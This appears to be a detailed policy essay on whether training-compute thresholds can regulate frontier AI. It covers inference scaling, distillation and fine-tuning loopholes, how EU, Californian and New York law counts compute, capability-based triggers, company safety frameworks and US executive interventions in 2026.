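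Reasoning models have greatly sped up progress. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. After the first reasoning models appeared, the highest score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Reasoning models had both more reinforcement learning and more inference, so it is hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from inference.

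The timing gives some reason to emphasize the role of training. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread by a pseudonymous writer, splits the index by company. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suggests that each jump marks when that company began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. The data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's later jump to AI agents helping with its research.

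### Cyber tasks at larger budgets

The best recent evidence on inference alone comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which kept the models fixed and varied how many tokens they could use. On its short cybersecurity tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took as many as 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million. On public software engineering tests, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance by about 25%.

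AISI found that success on the cyber tasks grows roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. This would be expected if some tasks take a thousand times as many tokens as others and the rest are spread fairly evenly in between. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports from the same research that models need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer. AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the true success rates precisely, and that more runs could shift its curves.

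The performance of older models levelled off early in these tests. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, an online summary that also covers tests by the security company Irregular, reports that these models planned badly and lost track of what they had done. Models released after November 2025 made good use of inference budgets 10 to 50 times larger. So the amount of inference a model can put to good use depends on its training, and has been growing.

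Another AISI measurement fixes the budget at 2.5 million tokens and estimates the longest task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on even its longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without the cap, success rates would be too high to calculate the measure. Newer models therefore get much more out of the same amount of inference, and they also gain more from extra inference. A tester who stops at a small budget can miss that additional gain.

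### Equal loss, unequal capability

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published unusually direct evidence about the training side in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer and the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, wrote the paper. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released its models' pretraining losses and suggested using such losses in a shared limit on development. Kaplan responded by releasing Anthropic's losses and comparing both companies' figures with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

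机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report on the post, gives these figures from it.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Each company measures loss on its own code, so only losses from the same company can be compared. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. At Epoch AI's rate of improvement for models without reasoning, a 22-point gain would take more than three and a half years, yet OpenAI released o3 less than a year after GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 scores 12 points lower than o3 but has a clearly lower loss, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

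Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan concludes a model's loss sets a minimum for its capability but no maximum. This matters for compute thresholds because the case for them depends on inferring loss from compute, then capability from loss. Here the second inference fails badly, even for models from the same company. Kaplan also considers total training compute a much worse guide to capability than loss, because algorithms have improved so fast. He thinks a developer might in future be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, though it would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

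Anthropic chose these examples while arguing against a competitor's proposal, but there is little reason to doubt the numbers. The loss figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI, and the scores for o1 and o3 in Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index nearly match those in the public version.

The cause of the gaps is less clear. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. But o3 also reasons at length on each question, which contributes to its score. The published comparison does not show how o3 would do if it had to answer immediately, or how GPT-4o would do with a thousand attempts. Ord had treated Grok 4 as weak evidence that large amounts of reinforcement learning add little by themselves, because the model was not much better despite all the compute xAI had used. The jump from GPT-4o to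 o3 is hard to reconcile with that as a general rule, although returns may well diminish after the first big gains.

The figures are also consistent with pretraining still mattering. Between Claude Fable 5 in June and Anthropic's strongest internal model in November, the loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 while the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Ord's papers started from reports that pretraining had nearly stalled, a premise that is now out of date. His argument about thresholds doesn't depend on it, because a model can gain from extra inference whether or not the next one has better pretraining.

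### A thousand attempts

An obvious repair would be to add inference to the training total. The amounts involved make this useless. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so it uses about 2 × 37 × 10^9 = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP for each token. If someone has it make 1,000 attempts at a task, each a million tokens long, that takes

1,000 × 10^6 × 7.4 × 10^10 ≈ 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP.

Pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the attempts add 0.002%.

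This leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which matter more in long tasks. In Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' approximation, the cost of a token is

2N + 2 × layers × attention width × context length.

DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, and its attention width (how many numbers each layer's attention part produces) is 16,384. When its context averages 100,000 tokens, the comparisons add 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The 1,000 attempts then take 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which is still less than 0.01% of pretraining.

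By Ord's rule of thumb, a thousandfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a 125-fold increase in training compute, if the model can use the extra inference. The combined total of training and inference compute would barely change, so a threshold on that total would not reflect the improvement.

A law could go further and count all the inference ever run on a model. DeepSeek-V3 would then reach the European threshold after processing about 90 trillion tokens, or 90 million attempts like those above. A popular service can reach that total through ordinary use. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite figures from Google and Meta in which inference already accounted for 60% or more of the energy used for machine learning, years before reasoning models. The total would mostly measure popularity, so a harmless homework helper could cross the threshold, while an attacker's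 thousand attempts would barely change the total. It would also be impossible to know the total before release.

### A model and a budget

Ord thinks inference-time reasoning is a problem for compute thresholds because they were meant to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". A model trained with a given amount of compute has one level of capability when it answers immediately, another when it reasons for an hour, and perhaps a much higher one when it makes a thousand attempts and has a way to check them. Any rule that took account of this would have to cover how people use the model as well as the model itself.

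A more useful question about a particular model is how large a budget it needs to succeed at a dangerous task, and who can afford that budget. The answer can change after release. If someone writes better software for running the model as an agent, or the price of tokens falls, a model that was harmless when its developer tested it may become dangerous without further training. Algorithmic progress also lowers the training compute needed for a given capability, but mostly through new models, which a regulator has a chance to catch.

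Performance plateaus are the main technical limit on this argument. If a model has no chance of solving a problem, a million attempts are no better than one, and Ord accepts that a model at the level of GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times the usual inference. Plateaus therefore give some protection against old and weak models, but AISI's results suggest that this protection is shrinking, at least for hacking, where an agent can test each idea as it goes. Evidence from cyber tasks may be less informative about biology, where checking an idea takes days or weeks in a laboratory. Ord also cites o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as the small o1-mini on a set of visual puzzles without its performance levelling off. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because o3 was a different and better-trained model.

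Cost is also a limit, but mainly on how widely people can use a capability. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This would constrain a criminal group that wants to attack thousands of companies at once, but would hardly affect someone who needs one working attack or one answer about a chemical weapon. According to the online summary of the AISI tests, a run of 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average and $60 at most, so a thousand average runs would cost about $10,000.

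Each equal gain requires doubling the budget, so the price eventually becomes prohibitive. Ten more doublings would turn a $10 run into one costing about $10,000. But Ellis-Mohr and colleagues also cite an estimate that the price of inference fell by 90% in 18 months, and a fall of that size allows more than three doublings at no extra cost.

Ord softened his conclusion between the two versions of his paper. In the first, he wrote that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of training-compute thresholds. In the October 2025 version, he wrote that regulators needn't abandon the thresholds, because models above them can use extra inference as well, and the most capable models will probably still be among those trained with the most compute. He is right about the ranking, since better-trained models should stay ahead at equal inference budgets. This is less reassuring about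 absolute danger, because models below the threshold also become more capable as budgets grow. For a regulator worried about biological weapons, that increase matters even if other models are more capable still.

Both versions suggest a two-part threshold that would cover every model above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to use long reasoning. When Ord proposed this, few models would have met the extra condition. As of late 2026, developers train nearly all leading models that way, so the rule would amount to a plain threshold of 10^24 FLOP and cover far more models.

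Ord also suggests testing models with realistic amounts of inference, and the European code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference compute into account. This helps only with models whose developers have to test them, which excludes models that fall below the training threshold.

### Overseeing inference

If a model's danger depends on how much compute it uses at inference, regulators might watch for heavy use of it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) surveys the options and sorts twenty mechanisms into those that monitor what people do with a model, those that verify claims about which model is running and how, and those that enforce limits on its use. For fifteen of the twenty, at least one major provider already sells or uses the underlying technology.

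That figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because the survey counts a mechanism as "currently deployable" if the basic technology is in commercial use, even if nobody has built the version a regulator would need. The ratings also assume a company that cooperates and a user of low or medium skill. Ansari rates none of the twenty as adequate against a government running its own models. The ratings are one researcher's judgements. A second rater checked seven of them, agreed exactly on five and differed slightly on the other two.

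The survey says that current thresholds do not address inference. This is correct about what triggers the duties, although the European code shows that inference can still matter once the duties apply.

Some proposals would require cloud companies to identify their customers and keep records, much as banks do. This is fairly practical for training, because a large run means one customer renting thousands of chips for months. Inference involves a huge number of small requests, many of them sent automatically, and inspecting them intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording a training run does.

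The thousand attempts in the example above would be very hard to notice. At the speed DeepSeek's chips averaged during pretraining, 7.4 × 10^19 FLOP takes about 60 chip-hours. Generating text uses chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed, 16 rented chips would finish in under two days. A run of 10^26 FLOP, by comparison, would take about 81 million chip-hours at the full pretraining speed. A cloud company that looked only at job size would have to flag an enormous number of ordinary customers to catch the thousand attempts.

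A company that serves its own model can detect distillation more easily than an observer who can only count chips, because it can read the requests. Anthropic traced distillation campaigns spread over thousands of fake accounts, but only after the campaigns had collected millions of answers. A careful attacker with one task needs far fewer answers and can divide the requests among several providers.

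None of this applies to people who run open-weight models on their own or rented hardware. Ansari rates only services from major commercial providers and treats local use as a gap in coverage. Anyone with the weights can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it, which leaves only outside controls, such as those a cloud company imposes on the hardware it rents out. For now, most people who want to run the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, have to rent the hardware.

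## Rules that count more of the compute

The simplest way to fix a compute threshold is to keep the number the same and count more of the compute towards it. A developer then can't get under the threshold by moving work from pretraining to a stage that doesn't count.

A wider count can only add compute that somebody used. When a student model learns from a large teacher, a rule could add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. A sparse model skips computation, so there is no extra compute to count. DeepSeek-V3 would stay at about a third of the European threshold even if officials counted every chip-hour that DeepSeek reported for it.

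### What California and the European Commission count

SB 53 counts later training as well as the original run, so a company that pretrains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and uses another 4 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning has a total of 1.2 × 10^26, which is over California's threshold. The vetoed SB 1047 was weaker on this point. Its text, available in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), set a separate fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million, which applied only if the starting model was already covered. A developer could apparently have heavily fine-tuned a model just under 10^26 operations without bringing it under the law.

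SB 53's list covers changes to the model itself. It does not mention synthetic data or the training of a teacher model, so a developer could reasonably leave the compute used for both out of its count.

The European rule is wider. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes synthetic data generation in the cumulative total, and the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. When a developer builds a model from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts too.

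The Commission also lists what providers may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing a model
- research and failed experiments that helped only by teaching people something
- training the reward models that score attempts in reinforcement learning
- training the teacher used in distillation

So the European total includes the compute used to run a teacher but not the compute used to train it. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter teacher and an 8-billion-parameter student, the provider would count about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and leave out 6.3 × 10^24, more than three-quarters of the combined compute.

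The Commission treats everything a provider does after starting a large pretraining run as work on the same model. The provider must keep track of the model's total compute and notify officials if later training takes that total over the threshold. Moonshot, for example, could not restart the count by releasing an upgraded Kimi K3 as K3.1 Pro.

These rules date from July 2025 and appear to be current. The web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives the date as 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, gives it as 18 July 2026, which is probably an error. The rules may still change, since an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

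### Models modified by another company

When one company modifies another's model, the Commission considers the modifier the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for other general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, confirms that the one-third rule never applies to the original provider.

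Most modifiers who pass this threshold only have to document their own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models, because the Commission thinks the original provider could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

The Commission set the threshold relative to the original model's training compute because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that fine-tuning had already changed a model's capabilities materially with far less compute. DeepSeek's distillation experiment is a clear example, since DeepSeek would have needed about 1,500 times the compute of one pass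 of fine-tuning to become the provider of the modified Qwen model.

The rule can also leave a model above the main threshold with no provider responsible for it. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold, but the first company's model is below it. The second company is not a provider either, because its modification used only 31% of the original compute, less than the one-third line. Officials could still treat it as a provider, because that line is only an indication and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

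### New York's distillation clause

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a student of a covered model if the compute for distilling it cost more than $5 million, however few operations the student's own training took. The Act defined distillation to include training on a larger model's outputs, so a student could be covered even if its developer had no access to the teacher's probabilities.

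The cost condition left open whether a student model's cost includes pretraining its base model when another company paid for that. R1 wasn't a covered teacher, but suppose it had been. At DeepSeek's training speed and the roughly $2 per chip-hour behind its published costs, one pass of distillation into the Qwen model would cost about $1,200, while pretraining the Qwen model would cost about $5.6 million. The student would therefore meet the condition only if the pretraining cost counted.

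The clause would also have missed students of any teacher below 10^26 operations, which includes most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The March 2026 amendments removed the clause. The Center for Data Innovation describes them as a switch to California's language, which has no equivalent clause. Governor Kathy Hochul had presented the Act as building on California's framework to create a common standard, so New York gave up its provision on distillation for the sake of uniformity. A common standard is a sensible aim for companies that must follow both laws, but adopting one is not evidence that the clause would have failed.

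### Four routes under a threshold

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) contains the most systematic catalogue of loopholes. It predates SB 53 and the European guidelines, so it deals with Executive Order 14110 and the text of the AI Act itself.

| Route | What the developer gains | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Extra training that a rule may not count | Count it when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
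| Model reuse, including distillation | Up to about ten times less compute | Cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for reused models |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold to between a half and a fifth for expanded models |
| Extra inference | About 100 times less training compute for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it |

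The 15% figure comes from a 2022 scaling study by DeepMind. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that random variation in its losses was about 1%, so a fall of 2% would be a detectable improvement. Under that study's scaling law, a 2% fall requires multiplying the compute by

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

which is an increase of 14.4%. They wanted to spare the huge number of people who fine-tune models lightly. But a developer could pretrain with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, add 14%, and stay outside the rule with a total of 1.08 × 10^26. The calculation also concerns loss, and DeepSeek's student became far better at mathematics with a tiny fraction of 15%. SB 53's plain addition is simpler and stricter.

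Besides distillation, model reuse includes two methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a student learns from expert teachers but can surpass them. In one experiment, the student needed about a tenth as many steps to match a model trained from scratch. "Reincarnation" reuses an earlier model's training to speed up a new one, with savings of 10 to 15 times when the new model matches the old one and 2 to 5 times when it surpasses it.

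The most worrying case is a company that trains a teacher model above the threshold, keeps it internal, and sells a student below the threshold. A rule covering every student of such a teacher would close this loophole if regulators found out about the teacher. In California, training the teacher already makes the company a frontier developer, but the company does not have to report on the student.

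European law may go further than Pistillo and Villalobos could have known. The European Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. A teacher used to make a commercial student might fit that description, though the company could reply that the Act exempts models used for research and development before they go on the market. The Commission also mentions distillation when it explains why it treats a model's successive versions as one model, so a student might inherit its teacher's status even though the student's compute total doesn't include the teacher's.

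The alternative fix, a tenfold lower threshold for reused models, has weaker support. Several of the examples behind it compare model sizes rather than compute. In the paper's chart of distilled language models, the best student models needed 60% less compute than other models, which is a 2.5-fold reduction rather than a tenfold one. Most leading developers now use distillation somewhere, so the lower threshold would become the normal one.

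Model expansion adds new parameters to a small trained model to make a larger one. In one experiment, expanded models needed about half the usual compute, even though training the small model had taken only 1% of the total. Counting that 1% would hardly change the result. Because expansion, like sparsity, actually reduces the compute needed, Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower threshold for expanded models rather than counting more of the compute.

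### Does the teacher's training count?

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers should count everything they use in a project, including teacher models, discarded versions and repeated rounds of training, because companies will otherwise move compute into whatever the rule exempts. Their proposal would exempt open resources that others provide for free, and work done only to reduce risks to society. Developers could estimate what they can't measure, but would have to publish an itemised account for auditors. Regulators would update the standards regularly and set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and reaching either would trigger the rules. With only one threshold, a developer could stay under it by choosing between human-written data, which is expensive but needs no compute, and synthetic data, which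 is cheap but needs a lot.

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by outside experts for the EU's Joint Research Centre, instead proposes counting computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training inputs that depend on the model's current state. (It shares its main title and one author, Lennart Heim, with the paper by Heim and Koessler.) The study would exclude computation used to generate synthetic text that other models could reuse, because such text works much like text written by people, but it acknowledges that the AI Act's recital suggests counting this computation.

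| Activity | European Commission | Joint Research Centre study | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic text | Counts, including discarded text | Excluded if reusable | Counts |
| Running a teacher for its probabilities | Counts under the general rule | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher | Excluded | Excluded | Counts, unless others released it openly |
| Training reward models | Excluded | Usually excluded | Counts |
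| Failed experiments | Excluded | Excluded | Counts |
| Training only for safety | Counts if it changes the parameters | Counts | Excluded, with a justification |

The case for counting the teacher's compute is that a student can get much of its ability from the teacher's training, but nobody can measure how much. A company might distil a teacher trained with more than 10^26 operations into a small model that runs on phones and has very little of the teacher's ability. Counting all of the teacher's compute would treat the two models alike. New York's cost floor was one way to exclude such small models.

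If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer may not know how much compute was used to train it. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate based on the price of the service and public information. The compute for generating the outputs is easier to bound, and usually small. On the rough assumption that Alibaba collected 151 million answers of 5,000 tokens each from a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating them took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.5% of the European threshold. Only the teacher's training could add much to the total. A company that used fake accounts to get the answers is also unlikely to declare them.

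Text from the public web is even harder to account for, because a developer often can't tell which pages a model wrote, so the Commission exempts publicly accessible synthetic data. But that seems to let a developer publish its own synthetic data and then leave out the compute used to make it. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues suggest still counting anything the same developer released within about six months before the new project began.

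Double counting is a problem when a teacher and student share a base model. Suppose a company pretrains a base model with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, turns one copy into a reasoning model with another 0.7 × 10^24, and distils that model into a second copy of the base. Adding the teacher's total to the student's gives 7.3 × 10^24, but the company used only 4.0 × 10^24 plus the small amount needed for distillation. The Joint Research Centre study has a sensible rule for merged models that would also work here, which is to count the shared base once and then add the compute unique to each part. If one teacher has many students, its training compute can correctly be counted in each student's total, because a threshold applies to each model separately.

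### What a complete total would miss

Even perfect accounting would solve only one of the three problems that Epoch AI identified in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team. That problem is compute used outside the usual stages, such as for distillation, synthetic data and reward models. Developers keep adding to these uses. Moonshot used models to build practice environments for Kimi K2, with tools, tasks and marking schemes, and developers also use models to select and improve training data.

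Another problem is that a FLOP used in one stage can improve a model far more than a FLOP used in another. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and o1 scored 77%. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI estimates that the extra reasoning training took less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, assuming that o1 was built on it. Some of the gain came from longer reasoning at inference, but using the same compute for more pretraining would have improved the scores by almost nothing. A regulator could give reasoning training more weight in the total, but nobody knows what the weight should be, and it probably depends on how good the base model is.

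The remaining problem is that tools and software add capability after training. Claude Code, for example, makes Anthropic's models much better at software work without further training by giving them access to files and other programs.

### Verifying the total

A wider definition gives regulators more figures to check. The Joint Research Centre study proposes that providers estimate their compute in two ways, from the hardware and from the model's parameters and data, and take the geometric mean. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. To limit paperwork, providers could skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero's would make up about 17%, so regulators might have to separately request details of the stage that taught the model to reason.

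Comparing two estimates takes little effort, and the AI Act already lets officials request the data. But both estimates come from the provider, so the comparison is better at catching mistakes than fraud. The study treats a mismatch as implausible only when one estimate is more than about ten times the other. A company that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and reported 9 × 10^24 in one of its estimates would pass this check.

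Cloud companies' rental records could provide independent evidence of compute use. These records are less useful when the developer owns the data centre or divides the work among several suppliers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so European officials would need other governments to cooperate or companies to volunteer.

Finding undeclared training runs is harder. The study suggests requiring cloud companies to identify large customers, mapping the largest clusters of chips, and tracking chip sales. Satellite images and energy use might reveal hidden clusters. Chips that securely record their own training work would be more reliable, but the technology did not exist when the study came out. Protected channels for whistleblowers need much less new infrastructure and would help with both kinds of concealment. The study concludes that comprehensive verification is probably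 not feasible without new laws or international agreements. For now, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the EU's AI Office relies mainly on technical discussions with companies.

The authors also propose estimating compute from a model's test scores and investigating models that do unusually well for the compute declared. This relies on the link between compute and test scores, which efficient techniques weaken. An investigator who judged DeepSeek-V3 by the standard of Llama 3.1 405B would suspect DeepSeek of hiding more than nine-tenths of its compute, even though the hardware records fit the declared figure. The method could still help find efficient models that deserve a closer look, whatever compute their developers declared.

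### Why inference stays outside

A rule can count the inference used to produce training data, which is sometimes most of the total compute. When AlphaGo Zero played against itself, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. A rule that ignored the search would miss more than 99% of the compute. A rule can also count the attempts that a language model generates during reinforcement learning.

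The AI Act's recital covers activities "prior to deployment", and the Joint Research Centre study excludes inference after release from a threshold meant for developers. Pistillo and Villalobos would count it. In their example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP and raises its inference compute from the usual 10^11 FLOP to 10^15. They call this a thousandfold increase, although it is ten-thousandfold, and treat it as equal to 100 times more training compute, so the model counts as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP.

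Converting inference compute into an equivalent amount of training compute could work for a service with a fixed inference budget. But for most models, the same weights would be under the threshold for one customer and over it for another, and the developer could not know the highest figure in advance. In mathematics and coding, where extra inference helps most, Pistillo and Villalobos admit that regulators might have to watch hundreds of models with far less training compute. The conversion rate also differs between tasks and changes as models improve. A regulator could set a standard inference budget, but it would have to test what each model can do with that budget to work out the right rate, and the test result would be more useful than the converted FLOP.

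## Triggers based on what a model can do

Regulators can also use test results directly, without converting them into FLOP. Under a capability-based trigger, duties begin when tests or expert judgement show that a model has a specified ability, regardless of the compute used to make it. Such a rule would treat DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B much alike, since they perform about equally well. It would also account for the effects of sparse designs, distillation and long reasoning without naming them, as long as the tests can detect those effects.

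### Four kinds of capability trigger

The capability trigger most directly tied to harm is a specific dangerous ability. Anthropic's 2024 safety policy, for example, called for stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.

A score on a general index makes it easier to compare models but is less specific. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a confidence range of 151.5 to 158.4. If a law set its threshold at 155, nobody could be sure whether the model exceeded it. The range covers nearly 7 points, or about half a year of progress at the rate since reasoning models appeared. Because the index averages over many subjects, a model built only for biology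 could be dangerous and still score low.

The EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most capable models, so the standard rises as those models improve. The Act does not specify how close a model has to be, so it is unclear whether Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched a three-month-old closed model in December 2026, would count. A relative standard also drops older models as better ones appear, even though the older models are no less capable than before. GLM 5.3 was some way behind the best closed models when it turned Firefox's security fixes into working attacks.

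The last kind of trigger is an official's judgement. The European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include parameters, data and compute, as well as benchmark results, how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomously it works, which tools it can use and how many people use it. Under the Act, a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market. Much of this list concerns resources or popularity, so a designation need not rest on a test of dangerous capabilities. The provider must wait six months after the designation before asking the Commission to reconsider.

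### Company frameworks and effective compute

Named abilities matter most in the leading companies' own safety frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" in similar areas, and its September 2025 version added harmful manipulation. Both frameworks call for stronger safeguards or security when a model reaches a level.

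The companies can also change their capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons. Such changes may be justified, since the first definitions were often vague. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow thresholds they write themselves, so a company about to reach one can legally redefine it.

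Early versions of these frameworks also used effective compute to decide when to test. If a developer's methods are a times as efficient as some older reference method, its effective compute is

E = a × C,

where C is the actual training compute. A developer could therefore reach the next round of tests by using more chips, better algorithms or both. Heim and Koessler put the growth of compute at about fourfold a year, and Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given result halves about every eight months. Together these make effective compute grow by a factor of about 4 × 2^(12/8) ≈ 11 a year.

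| Company and date of the rule | Test again after effective compute grows by | Time this takes at 11-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 3.4 months |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 6.9 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 8.9 months |

None of the three companies kept its original rule. In 2024 Anthropic limited the fourfold test to areas relevant to the risks, and added an alternative trigger of six months' worth of improvements in post-training and elicitation. By 2026 it was assessing its models in periodic risk reports, with a separate review before staff could use a new model. OpenAI's 2025 revision tied testing mainly to planned releases. Google DeepMind dropped the fixed multiple but kept early-warning tests, which are meant to alert it before a model reaches a critical level.

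Reasoning models exposed a weakness in triggers based on effective compute. Developers usually infer effective compute from the pretraining loss, by estimating how much compute the older method would have needed to reach it. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining and doesn't change that loss. Although o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o, the tiny difference in their losses corresponds to about 5% more compute on the 2020 scaling curve, too little to trigger a new test under any of these rules. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also promised to test every three months, and that rule would have required testing o3.

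### The American interventions of June 2026

The United States tried a much less structured form of official judgement. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* explains that the order required national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

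Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but in practice nobody could use the model until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations vetted by officials (Stratfor, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

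None of this depended on training compute. The government acted against a particular model within three days of its release, far faster than a legislature could have changed a threshold. But it published no criteria, so no other developer could tell whether its own next model would be stopped. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the system arbitrary and suggested that the real motive was a long quarrel over the military use of Claude. Without a published test, outsiders cannot tell whether that is true. Anthropic itself had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though not in this way.

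The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the result an involuntary licensing regime, and an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare reached much the same conclusion in October. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described it as part of a wider pattern of governing by broad executive discretion. The government reportedly completed the framework in early August but declined to make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

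There is good reason to keep a benchmark's questions secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass it. That reason doesn't apply to the passing score or the procedure. Developers can't plan for a score and procedure they don't know, whereas they can predict fairly accurately whether a training run will exceed 10^26 FLOP.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is an intermediate measure between compute and tested capability. It reflects improvements in algorithms, data and model design that a FLOP count misses, and a developer can measure it before post-training begins. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a measure that companies could share.

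On a text of T tokens, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log q_t,

where q_t is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's own code gives a perplexity of about 2.1, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about two equally likely tokens.

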